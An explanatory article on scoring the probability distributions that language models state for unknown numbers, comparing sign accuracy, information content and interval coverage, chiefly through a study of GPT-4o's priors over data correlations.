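# Judging the probability distributions that language models state: sign accuracy, information content and interval coverage

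## What it means for a language model to state a probability distribution

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time. People often ask these models for numbers, such as the share of adults in a country who smoke, the correlation between two columns of a spreadsheet, or the size of next year's deficit. The model cannot look up many of these answers, because nobody has published them or because they depend on future events. A probability distribution shows how far off an estimate may be, which a single figure does not. It spreads a total probability of 1 over the values the number could take, with more on the likelier values.

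A *stated distribution* is a probability distribution over an unknown number, obtained from a language model. *Elicitation* is the procedure for obtaining it, a term statisticians already used for interviews with human experts. Once the true value is known, one can check whether the best guess had the right sign, how much probability density the distribution assigned to the true value, and, over many questions, how often the stated intervals contain the true value. The same model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

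### Densities, intervals and priors

The correlation coefficient, usually written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. The sign of r gives the direction of the relationship, and its distance from zero gives the strength. For example, daily temperature and ice cream sales have a strong positive correlation.

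Because r can take any value from −1 to 1, the probability of any exact value is zero, so probabilities are assigned to intervals. The *density* at a point is the probability per unit of length around it. Someone who knows nothing about two quantities might treat every r as equally likely. The range is 2 units long and the total probability must be 1, so the density is 0.5 everywhere, and the probability that r lies between 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. This distribution is the *uniform baseline*, the usual way to represent knowing nothing.

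Someone better informed would concentrate the probability around a best guess. The most common shape for this is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Two numbers define it completely: the mean, where the curve peaks, and the standard deviation, which sets its width. About 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak.

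A 95% interval is a range that is supposed to contain the true value with 95% probability, and the 95% is its *nominal level*. Textbooks distinguish several kinds. A credible interval expresses a degree of belief about a fixed unknown value. A confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and a prediction interval concerns a future observation. Studies of language models use these terms fairly loosely. For example, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, ask models for a "95% confidence interval" and then analyse the replies as credible intervals. All these kinds are tested by how often they contain the true value, so the term *stated interval* can cover them all.

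A *prior* is a distribution that expresses belief about a quantity before one sees the data. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with new data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial analyst sizing the market for a young company, who has to make a first estimate from general knowledge of the industry and should indicate how confident they are in it. A narrow prior takes more data to shift than a wide one, so a narrow prior that is far from the true value takes a lot of data to correct.

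### Why a single number is not enough

The case for stating forecasts as probability distributions predates language models. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasts should take this form because they reduce uncertainty without removing it. One of their examples is the Bank of England's inflation report. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, ranks single numbers, intervals and full distributions in increasing order of sophistication, and notes that the choice between them matters most for a firm with a service level to meet. A shop that wants to run out of bread on no more than one day in twenty needs to know the level that demand exceeds only that often. That level depends on the tail of the distribution, so average demand is of little use.

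People now put similar questions to language models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests them on 1,000 forecasting questions, one of which asks for the annual silver supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces (the answer was 117.6). Qin and Andriushchenko built the test because many decisions in economics and public health depend on how much of something will happen, whereas earlier tests mostly asked whether it would. They also observe that when a user asks for, say, the population of Montreal in 2027, models such as GPT-5.1 offer a range without being asked for one.

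Some uses of language models require a probability distribution. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, used language models to produce priors for the weights in simple medical prediction models. In a study of people living with dementia, a model for detecting urinary tract infections from home sensors reached good accuracy more than six months earlier with these priors than with uninformative ones, because it needed fewer labelled cases. Priors traditionally come from human experts, who must first be trained to think in probabilities, and Capstick and colleagues point out that this is expensive and sometimes impossible. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, want to use priors to sort thousands of machine-found correlations by how surprising they are. An observed correlation of 0.8 is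 unsurprising if the prior centres on 0.7, but one of −0.2 may be worth investigating if the prior centres on 0.5.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

The obvious way to get a probability distribution from a language model is to ask for it in words. In the simplest version, the model writes a mean and a standard deviation, and the analyst reads these as a normal distribution. Capstick and colleagues do this with 100 differently worded prompts and mix the 100 resulting distributions into one prior, which can have almost any shape. Renda and colleagues let the model choose a normal distribution, a beta (for proportions between 0 and 1) or a lognormal (for positive quantities with a long upper tail, such as company valuations).

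This requires some technical skill as well as knowledge of the subject. The parameters of a lognormal are on a logarithmic scale, so Renda and colleagues warn the model that writing 30 for a price of about 30 dollars would put the median at ten trillion. They also tell the model to express uncertainty about the population figure and leave out the variation between individuals, because the two are easy to confuse. For example, the average height of adult men may be known to within one or two centimetres, even though individual men differ by many.

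The model can instead write an interval or a set of quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the 5% and 95% quantiles bound a 90% interval. Hobor and colleagues ask for a value, a lower bound and an upper bound, for example for the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, a personality trait. In one version of their prompt, Renda and colleagues ask for five quantiles, from the 5% to the 95%. Qin and Andriushchenko think intervals are more practical to elicit and score than whole distributions. But two end points do not determine a density, so anyone who wants one has to assume a shape for the curve between and beyond them.

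Repeated sampling produces a distribution without asking the model to describe its uncertainty. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or one or more digits) and then usually picks one with some randomness. Asking for the same number 50 times may therefore produce different answers, and the analyst treats their spread as the distribution. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill et al., 2024) draws 50 samples for each number and takes the median and a 95% interval. The method is slow because one number can take several tokens, and each token requires another run of the model.

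Researchers can also compute the distribution directly from the model's *token probabilities*, without drawing samples. Requeima and colleagues do this digit by digit. To find the probability that the answer lies between 1.0 and 1.1, they multiply the probability that the model begins with "1", the probability that a decimal point follows, and the probability that a "0" comes after that. They then divide the product by 0.1, the width of the bin, to get a density. Because "12" is also how 120 and 1,200 begin, they end every number in the prompt with a special closing token. They report that the result closely matched what sampling gave, which is expected because both methods use the same probabilities.

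Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used estimation puzzles whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. A model can answer with just the exponent (13 for the pennies), so the probabilities of its first token are enough to give its distribution over answers. But of the three commercial models in their main comparison, only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an interface that exposed enough of these probabilities. When a model's weights are open, its internal state can also be used. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained a small auxiliary network to predict the quantiles of a model's answers from that state, before the model writes any digits.

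The choice of method often depends on cost and access. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which studies choices among travel destinations rather than numerical estimates, used written distributions because neither alternative was feasible at its scale. The methods also measure slightly different things. A model generates a written standard deviation as text, so it need not match the spread of the model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Experiments are needed to determine whether one method gives better distributions than another.

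### Calibration, sharpness and overconfidence

Researchers often call these distributions a model's beliefs, but one can score the distributions without settling whether models have beliefs. Gneiting and colleagues follow the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that one should assess forecasts only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, wherever the forecasts came from. The vocabulary of weather forecasting therefore applies unchanged to language models.

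*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% should happen. It depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. They compare a forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of the weather every day with one who studies the current state of the atmosphere. Both pass the standard calibration check, but the second forecaster's distributions are sharper and much more useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

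A model is *overconfident* if the distributions it states are too narrow for its errors, and *underconfident* if they are too wide. For example, if only sixty of a hundred 95% intervals contain the true value, the model is overconfident. Even a wide interval can be too narrow if the errors are very large.

### One case scored three ways

In a constructed example, a model gives a normal distribution for a correlation, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The true value turns out to be 0.2.

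*Sign accuracy* is the share of cases in which the best guess and the true value have the same sign. Both are positive here, so the case counts as a success. The measure only makes sense for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as correlations and changes, and not for prevalences, which can't be negative.

*Coverage* is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 0.30 to 0.70. The true value lies outside it, so this case counts as a miss. Coverage is informative only over many cases, because one in twenty 95% intervals should miss even when the model is well calibrated.

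*Information content* is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the distribution gave the true value, averaged over cases. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. Many papers call the same quantity the negative log-likelihood. The density of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ at a point x is

f(x) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

In the example, the density is 3.99 × exp(−4.5), or about 0.044, and its negative logarithm is about 3.1 nats. The uniform baseline gives every value a density of 0.5, for a negative logarithm of 0.69 nats. In this case, the model did far worse than a distribution that expresses complete ignorance, even though it had the direction right.

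Now keep the best guess and widen the standard deviation to 0.4.

| Distribution | Sign | 95% interval | Contains 0.2? | Density at 0.2 | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, SD 0.1 | right | 0.30 to 0.70 | no | 0.044 | 3.1 nats |
| Normal, mean 0.5, SD 0.4 | right | −0.28 to 1.28 | yes | 0.75 | 0.3 nats |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | no best guess | −0.95 to 0.95 | yes | 0.5 | 0.69 nats |

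The wide curve extends past 1, the highest value a correlation can take. Cutting it off at −1 and 1 and rescaling the rest to a total probability of 1 changes its interval to roughly −0.30 to 0.95 and its information content to about 0.17 nats. The narrow curve has almost no probability beyond 1, so the same correction barely changes it.

Widening the distribution can also worsen its score. If the true value had been 0.45, the narrow distribution would have scored about −1.3 nats and the wide one about 0.0, where lower is better (the score is negative when the density exceeds 1). Before any cutoff is applied, the narrow distribution scores better whenever the true value is within about 0.17 of the best guess. Whether a standard deviation of 0.1 is overconfident therefore depends on how large the errors usually are.

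### Four views of what to measure

People can draw different conclusions from these numbers about which measure to trust. Some think a user needs all three, because each can look good while another looks bad. Others think direction matters most, because people mostly want to know whether two things rise together, and they treat the widths as a refinement. A statistician may reply that the log-likelihood is enough on its own, since it already penalises both a misplaced centre and an unsuitable width. Still others put coverage first, because 95% intervals that contain the truth half the time are false statements, however good the best guesses inside them.

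Part of this dispute is about logic, in particular whether a good average log-likelihood can hide a failure that matters to users. The rest is empirical. It concerns how often the intervals of current models contain the truth, whether the model or the way people ask is the cause if those intervals are too narrow, and whether overconfidence misleads users more than a wrong sign or a vague answer would. If a simple correction afterwards can fix the widths, it is less clear how much poor coverage should count against a model.

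## The view that all three measures are needed

Gong and Castro Fernandez, two computer scientists at the University of Chicago, report sign accuracy, information content and coverage side by side, and give a separate reason for each, based on how they want the distributions to be used. Their study dates from June 2025, and they presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

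### Sorting correlations by surprise

Software can now compute every correlation in a large collection of tables. Nexus, a system that Gong and Castro Fernandez helped to build, found 40,538 of them in Chicago's open data. Most are of no interest. For example, the number of visitors to a library rises with the number of books it lends. An expert who has to read thousands of such findings will be slow to reach a good one. Sorting by strength doesn't help much, because the strongest correlations are often the most obvious, such as those between values of the same attribute in two years.

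Gong and Castro Fernandez instead sort correlations by surprise, measured by the density that the model's prior gives to the observed correlation. The model receives a description of the two variables but none of the data. The correlations with the lowest density go to the expert.

For this to work, the best guess must have the right sign and be about the right size, so they report sign accuracy and the average absolute error. They use information content to judge the prior over a whole collection. If the prior gives most observed correlations a high density, few are left for the expert to read. They use coverage to check for overconfidence, because a prior that is too narrow makes small deviations look like discoveries, and the expert then spends time on false alarms.

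The average error of the best guesses in the study, 0.26, can be used to illustrate the size of this last effect. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation 0.26 away from the best guess has a density of 0.14, well below the uniform baseline of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.4, its density is 0.81. An analyst who flags everything below 0.5 would therefore flag an average-sized error in the first case but not in the second.

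### The benchmark

The study tests priors on 2,096 pairs of variables with known correlations. Of these, 96 come from Cause-Effect Pairs, a collection in which one variable of each pair is known to cause the other. Joris Mooij and colleagues described its first full version, with 100 pairs from 37 data sets, in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014).

The other 2,000 pairs come from Kaggle, a website where people share data sets. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?*, Trummer (2023) had downloaded about 4,000 tables from the site and computed correlations among the first ten columns of each. Gong and Castro Fernandez added a summary of each data set. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to remove columns with meaningless names such as "Unnamed: 0", and kept only correlations that were statistically significant at the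 5% level. Far too many of the remaining 7,045 correlations were near the extremes, so they divided the range from −1 to 1 into ten equal bins and drew 200 pairs from each.

Balancing the sample makes the uniform baseline harder to beat. In a collection full of strong correlations, a distribution with most of its probability near −1 and 1 would score better than the uniform one without using any information about the individual pair. In the balanced sample, the true values are spread almost evenly, so hardly any fixed distribution can improve on the uniform baseline's 0.69 nats. A prior that scores clearly lower must therefore contain information about the individual pairs. Real collections are not balanced, however, and the share of correct signs depends heavily on how strong the correlations are, so an average over this sample does not apply to a repository with a different mix.

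### From token probabilities to a density

Gong and Castro Fernandez call their method the Logit-based Calibrated Prior. They give GPT-4o the names and descriptions of the two columns and their table. They ask for the correlation coefficient in a fixed format, but do not ask about uncertainty.

Suppose the model writes 0.69. At each token position, the interface also lists the most likely alternatives with their probabilities. The last token may be "69", for example, with alternatives such as "60" or "70", and a minus sign could have appeared in the first position. The method forms every combination of these tokens and discards any that does not spell a number between −1 and 1. It multiplies the token probabilities within each remaining combination, and if two combinations spell the same number, such as "0.65" and ".65", it adds their probabilities. It then divides each probability by the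 total, which gives candidate correlations r₁, r₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1.

The method needs only one answer per pair, so it takes much less computation than repeated sampling, but it is an approximation. The probabilities at each position depend on the tokens that the model wrote before it. A candidate with a minus sign therefore gets its digits from probabilities that the model computed after writing a positive number.

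At this point the distribution is a set of spikes. If the candidates are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.63 has no density at all. Gong and Castro Fernandez therefore put a small bell curve, called a kernel, on each candidate and add the kernels up, weighted by the probabilities. They cut the result off at −1 and 1 and rescale it:

f(r) = (1/Z) × Σⱼ pⱼ × 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(r − rⱼ)² / (2σ²)), for r between −1 and 1.

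Z is the share of the summed curve that lies between −1 and 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the kernels, which is the same for every candidate and every pair of variables.

The parameter σ sets the width of the distribution. Gong and Castro Fernandez found that σ = 0.4 gave the lowest average negative log-likelihood on 300 pairs that are not in the benchmark. They argue that a model's tendency to be overconfident or underconfident is stable as long as the model, the prompt and the quantity stay the same, so one σ works for all pairs. If any of these changes, they recommend tuning σ again.

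Suppose the token probabilities put 10% on 0.4, 60% on 0.5 and 30% on 0.6, and the true correlation is 0.2. With a kernel width of σ = 0.08, the density at 0.2 is about 0.025, a log loss of 3.7 nats. With σ = 0.4, the density is about 0.82, a log loss of 0.2 nats. The best guess is 0.52 in both cases, but the second distribution is so wide that its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.95, which leaves the sign uncertain.

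### Four priors on three measures

The study compares this prior with the uniform baseline and two other priors. One, the Gaussian prior, is a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1, with a mean and standard deviation supplied by GPT-4o. The other uses the same candidates and probabilities as the calibrated prior, but takes σ from a textbook formula called Scott's rule, 1.06 × s × n^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the candidates and n is their effective number.

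| Prior | Standard deviation (of each kernel, in the last two rows) | Sign accuracy | Information content | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | – | about 50%, by random guess | 0.69 nats | 92.3% |
| Gaussian written by the model | 0.10 (median) | at most 78.8% | 4.10 nats | 49.1% |
| Kernels with Scott's rule | 0.08 (median) | 78.8% | 1.73 nats | 59.9% |
| Logit-based Calibrated Prior | 0.40 (fixed) | 78.8% | 0.27 nats | 89.2% |

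The last two rows are the study's most useful evidence on what to measure. Both priors are built from the same answers from the same model and differ only in the width of their kernels. Both get the sign right in 78.8% of cases, but the wider one gives the true correlation about four times as much density (in the geometric mean, which an average of logarithms reflects), and its intervals contain the truth 89% of the time instead of 60%. Someone who checked only signs would call the two equally good, even though the narrow one is worse than assuming nothing when measured by information content.

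Coverage alone would mislead in a different way, because the uniform baseline ranks first. Its 95% interval is −0.95 to 0.95 for every pair, so it misses only the correlations outside those limits. But it is useless for sorting correlations by how surprising they are, because it makes them all equally surprising.

Information content does better than sign accuracy or interval coverage. It ranks the calibrated prior first and both overconfident priors behind the uniform baseline. The Gaussian prior gives the truth only about a thirtieth of the baseline's density. The table shows no case where information content gets the order wrong, so the study's results give weaker support to the claim that information content is not enough than to the same claim about signs or coverage.

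The argument for keeping sign accuracy and coverage alongside information content has to be that a single number does not identify the fault. The uniform baseline scores 0.69 nats. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 also averages 0.69 nats if the errors in its best guesses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.27 (ignoring the cut-off at −1 and 1). Its guesses are reasonable, but its intervals contain the truth only about 72% of the time. Widening the bell curve would improve its score, whereas the uniform baseline lacks information about the pairs and would not benefit from widening. Sign accuracy and coverage distinguish these two cases, which have the same average log-likelihood.

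Gong and Castro Fernandez also compared the calibrated prior with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that Trummer had trained to predict whether two columns are correlated. This comparison tests only the prior's best guess, because they got a yes or no from the prior by checking whether its peak lay above the threshold for what counts as correlated. The prior did better at every threshold, with an accuracy of up to 84%, even though they retrained RoBERTa for each threshold on a fifth of the benchmark. The prior's width hardly affects this result, so the kernels with Scott's rule should have done about as well.

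### Eighty-four reversed contexts

A model could also score well on all three measures because it has memorised the correlations. Trummer thought this unlikely for the models he tested. Kaggle's tables are widely discussed on the web but, as far as he knew, nobody had published correlations for them on a large scale before those models were trained. That argument is weaker for GPT-4o, because Trummer's benchmark was available for download before OpenAI released the model.

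To test for memorisation, Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 of the cause-effect pairs for which the model had the right sign, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent a short scenario for each in which the correlation would plausibly have the opposite sign. They checked by hand that the logic of all 84 scenarios held and that none revealed the answer. GPT-4o then estimated the correlation under each new scenario. Because no data exist for imaginary scenarios, they used the original correlation with its sign reversed as the true value.

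The calibrated prior had the new sign right in 80 of 84 cases (95.2%), and its 95% intervals contained the assumed value in 78 (92.9%). Its information content was 0.25 nats, almost the same as on the main benchmark. In one of the four sign errors, the scenario described cars with engines so unstable that drivers of powerful ones accelerate slowly for fear of an explosion. Horsepower should then correlate positively with the time to reach 100 km/h. The model's explanation correctly described the slower acceleration and longer times but still gave the correlation as negative.

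This is good evidence that GPT-4o used the description it was given and did not merely recall a number. It is weaker evidence about widths, because reversing the sign of the original correlation is a sensible guess at the truth, but the true correlation could be any size. Coverage and information content here therefore measure agreement with an assumption. The prompt was also different, with added instructions to use the scenario and give an explanation, and Gong and Castro Fernandez do not report retuning σ, although their own rule requires it. They also mistakenly list the uniform baseline's coverage as 92.3%, which is not a possible share of 84 cases and is identical to the figure from the main benchmark.

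The test also leaves out the Kaggle pairs, which make up 95% of the benchmark.

### How much of the result is tuning

The calibrated prior is the only one of the four whose width was fitted to known correlations. The study's appendices contain no version of the Gaussian prior with rescaled standard deviations, or of the kernel baseline with a fitted σ (which would be the calibrated prior). Gong and Castro Fernandez write that Scott's rule does not apply here because it assumes independent samples from the distribution being estimated. Token probabilities are not samples of true correlations, so the width it gives reflects how much the model's answers vary but not how wrong they tend to be.

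A rough calculation suggests that the Gaussian prior would have caught up almost completely. GPT-4o wrote a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases, apparently because it had in mind the sampling error of a study with 100 observations. Suppose it had written 0.1 every time. Then the average information content depends only on the root-mean-square error e of the best guesses:

4.10 = ln(0.1 × √(2π)) + e² / (2 × 0.1²).

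This gives an e of about 0.33. Keeping the same best guesses but setting every standard deviation to 0.33 lowers the average to about 0.31 nats, compared with 0.27 for the calibrated prior. This calculation leaves out the cut-off at −1 and 1 and the quarter of cases with other standard deviations. But if errors are normally distributed, the same assumptions imply that about 45% of the original intervals would contain the truth, close to the 49.1% in the study.

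Gong and Castro Fernandez also argue against the Gaussian because the token probabilities do not follow a bell curve. A chi-square test rejected the normal shape for 2,095 of the 2,096 pairs. This probably matters less than it seems, because the test treats each set of probabilities as a summary of 1,000 draws, a number they chose, and a larger number makes rejection more likely. A preference for round values, such as 0.7 over 0.69, would be enough to make the test reject a normal shape. Kernels with a standard deviation of 0.4 smooth away all such details. The median kernel of 0.08 under Scott's rule implies that the candidates for a typical pair had a spread of only about 0.1, so nearly all the width of the calibrated prior comes from the tuned kernel. The prior is therefore close to a best guess with the same broad curve around it for every pair.

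The Gaussian baseline had a second handicap because the correlation study used a single wording of the prompt. The method it adapts, by Capstick and colleagues, mixes the answers to 100 rewordings, which widens the distribution wherever the answers disagree. Mixing might not have added much width, though. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors from different paraphrases of a prompt. If every wording leads to nearly the same mistake, the disagreement between wordings does little to indicate the size of that mistake.

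Another method that uses token probabilities also relies on tuned widths. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi, 2026) compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word in a sentence about a variable's effect, and averages the result over ten phrasings. To set the prior's width, it multiplies the variation between phrasings by one constant and adds another, both chosen for good performance on prediction tasks. The paper then judges the priors by how well the resulting models rank cases, which does not test whether the widths were right.

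The study is therefore weak evidence that token probabilities give better priors than asking for a standard deviation in words. This doesn't affect its comparison between the two kernel widths. If anything, the large effect of tuning strengthens the case for measuring more than sign accuracy, because changing a single constant, without changing any signs, accounts for most of the difference between a prior that is worse than useless and a fairly good one.

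Even after tuning, coverage was 89.2% instead of 95%, or about 226 misses where a well-calibrated prior would have had 105. With more than 2,000 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain this, even if pairs from the same table tend to miss together. Part of the reason may be that Gong and Castro Fernandez chose σ to minimise the average information content, and that σ need not bring coverage to 95%. They describe the result as strong calibration, but someone who cares mainly about coverage would say that the prior is still overconfident.

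### Other models and other quantities

All these numbers come from one model, released in 2024. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between direction and width in three other models. They asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT for normal priors on the effects of risk factors for heart disease, such as age, sex and cholesterol, and on the effects of ingredients on the strength of concrete. Each model proposed two sets of priors, one moderately informative and the other wider and weakly informative.

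In the heart disease example, every moderately informative prior had the same sign as the estimate from the data. Riegler and colleagues scored the priors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, like information content, is high when a prior puts little density where the data indicate the true value lies. The scores still ranged from 0.05 to 18.00, and both extremes came from Gemini. Its prior for one electrocardiogram measurement fitted the data almost exactly, while its prior for sex was far too narrow for the size of its error.

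Some priors were too wide and others too narrow. ChatGPT's weakly informative priors had the worst average in that example, 4.19. They were extremely wide and centred on zero, so they left out even the information about direction that the model evidently had. Gemini's moderately informative priors did about as badly, at 4.04, because they were too narrow. All three models expressed more confidence in their moderately informative sets, although Claude's and Gemini's wider sets scored better. The ranking of the models means little with only six risk factors and one data set, but the example does not depend on the token-based method or on GPT-4o.

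Zou and Liu asked newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for regression coefficients, which describe the effect of one variable while the others are held fixed. In three problems that they derived from formulas in physics and economics, Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the right sign, but the sizes were inaccurate. Sign agreement was lower on six public data sets, ranging from 50% to 88%. The share of true coefficients that fell inside the stated 95% intervals ranged from 10% to 100% across their benchmarks. Such extremes can occur fairly easily in a problem with ten or fewer coefficients. Still, if some of these intervals are much too narrow and others are already wide enough, a single constant like the one Gong and Castro Fernandez fitted would correct the first group but make the second needlessly wide.

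## The view that direction is what matters

Many decisions depend only on whether a quantity is above or below zero. A health agency needs to know whether a leaflet raises or lowers vaccination rates, and a trader needs to know whether a price will go up or down. Sign accuracy measures how often a model gets the direction right. It requires only a best guess from the model, so there is no need to assume a shape for the distribution or get token probabilities from the model's provider. Readers can also understand "right about the direction in 79 cases out of 100" without knowing what a nat is.

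### Profit and direction

Economists debated this long before language models existed. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, tried to explain why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well on the usual measures of error. They compared measures such as root-mean-squared error with the profits from using the forecasts, and found only very weak relationships. Profit was more strongly related to directional accuracy, according to the summary of their results in *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, an Economics Network case study for university teachers.

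In the case study's deliberately extreme example, a variable rises by 0.5 units every period. Forecast A is a fall of 0.5 each time, and forecast B is a rise of 100.5. A is off by 1 unit and B by 100, but a trader would bet the right way every time by following B and the wrong way every time by following A.

*Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) reports a similar result for exchange rates. Profit is more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the error, although the right direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade.

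This evidence applies better to trading than to most uses of a stated distribution. A trader who stakes the same amount each time, and chooses only between buying and selling, makes money by predicting direction correctly, almost by definition. But the profit also depends on the size of the movements. A trader who is wrong about four movements of 1 unit and right about one of 10 units has a sign accuracy of 20% and a profit of 6 units. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* therefore favours scores that account for both the sign and the size of the actual movement.

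### Chance and base rates

Gong and Castro Fernandez count a case as a success if r̂ × r is greater than zero, where r̂ is the correlation at the peak of the prior and r is the observed one. If r̂ is exactly zero, the product is zero and the case counts as a failure. When they gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of columns whose names were random strings, it put the correlation at exactly zero every time. That was a sensible answer, but it would score 0% under their rule, while choosing the sign by coin toss would score about 50%.

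The chance level is not always 50%. If 80% of the true values are positive, a forecaster who always answers "positive" is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the individual cases. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised a test that corrects for this and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. It compares the observed share of correct signs, p, with the share to expect if guesses and outcomes were unrelated:

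p* = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b),

where a is the share of outcomes that are positive and b is the share of guesses that are positive. The test divides p − p* by its standard error. In the version in statsmodels, a software library for statistics, the result simplifies to √n × φ, where n is the number of cases and φ is the correlation between the signs of the guesses and the signs of the outcomes. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2.

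Suppose 80 of 100 true values are positive, and a model guesses "positive" 80 times and gets the sign right in 76 cases. Guesses made at the same rate but unrelated to the true signs would be right in about 68. Here φ is 0.25 and the test statistic is 2.5, so the model's guesses are very probably related to the true signs. Yet its sign accuracy is 76%, four points lower than the 80% achieved by always answering "positive". For a forecaster who does that, p equals p* and the standard error is zero, so the test gives no result.

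*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* discusses a simpler correction, the Kuipers score. This is the share of positive outcomes that the forecaster called positive, minus the share of negative outcomes that the forecaster wrongly called positive. The model in the example scores 85% − 60%, or 25 points, and the forecaster who always answers "positive" scores zero.

Balanced sampling removes the problem, because if half of the true values are positive, p* is 50% whatever the share of positive guesses. In the correlation benchmark, half of the 2,000 Kaggle pairs are positively correlated and half negatively. Even if all the other 96 pairs were positively correlated, always answering "positive" would score only 52%. GPT-4o's score of 78.8% therefore reflects real knowledge about direction.

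A short record is weak evidence of skill, because each forecast adds only one right or wrong answer. A forecaster with 20 forecasts needs at least 15 correct directions to rule out chance at the 5% level. *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts* (2003) tested the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists, who forecast interest rates a year ahead, in this way. Few of them did well enough individually to rule out chance, although the panel as a whole did.

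### Where the wrong signs occur

Gong and Castro Fernandez found that GPT-4o's sign accuracy was lowest for true correlations near −0.15, rose sharply beyond about 0.3 in either direction, and was nearly perfect from 0.7. Pairs with absolute correlations from 0.6 to 1 make up 40% of the balanced Kaggle sample. Average accuracy was 78.8%, so if the model made almost no mistakes on those pairs, it was right on only about 65% of the rest. The low point is slightly below zero, which suggests that the model tends to answer "positive" and so mistakes weak negative correlations for positive ones.

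Defenders of sign accuracy can reply that these mistakes do little harm. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. At −0.15 this is about 2%, and at 0.7 it is 49%. An analyst who expects 0.05 when the truth is −0.05 has the wrong sign but is off by only 0.1, and would hardly act differently knowing the truth. That error is much smaller than the 0.7 error of an analyst who expects 0.1 when the truth is 0.8, even though the second analyst has the right sign. The defence doesn't cover larger sign errors, such as a guess of 0.6 when the true correlation is −0.05. Sign accuracy counts that guess as the same mistake as a guess of 0.05, although a guess of 0.6 could mislead someone badly.

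Small experiments show a similar pattern. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) distinguishes two errors in statistically significant results, a wrong sign (Type S) and a wrong magnitude (Type M). It measures Type M error by the exaggeration ratio, the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect. Both errors depend on a study's power, its probability of producing a significant result. At 80% power, about one significant estimate in a million has the wrong sign, and the average exaggeration is 12%. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, but wrong signs do so only below about 10%, where the true effect is less than about 0.65 standard errors from zero.

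In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% in the other groups. Other research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 percentage point. If it is 0.1 points, a significant result from a survey of this size has the wrong sign 46% of the time and overstates the effect 77-fold on average. If it is a full point, the result has the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstates the effect eightfold on average.

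The sign is usually the most reliable part of an estimate, which is a reason to use it. But this also makes sign accuracy a fairly easy test to pass, because estimates get the size wrong much more readily than the sign. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that it is more useful to test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size, which a correct sign does not show.

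Type S errors also differ from the sign errors in the correlation study because they include only significant results. The nearest equivalent for a stated distribution would be a 95% interval that lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval excludes zero when the centre is more than about 0.2 from zero. For one with a standard deviation of 0.4, cut off at −1 and 1, the centre must be more than about 0.85 from zero. Counting only these confident errors would therefore distinguish the narrow and wide kernel priors, which have identical sign accuracy.

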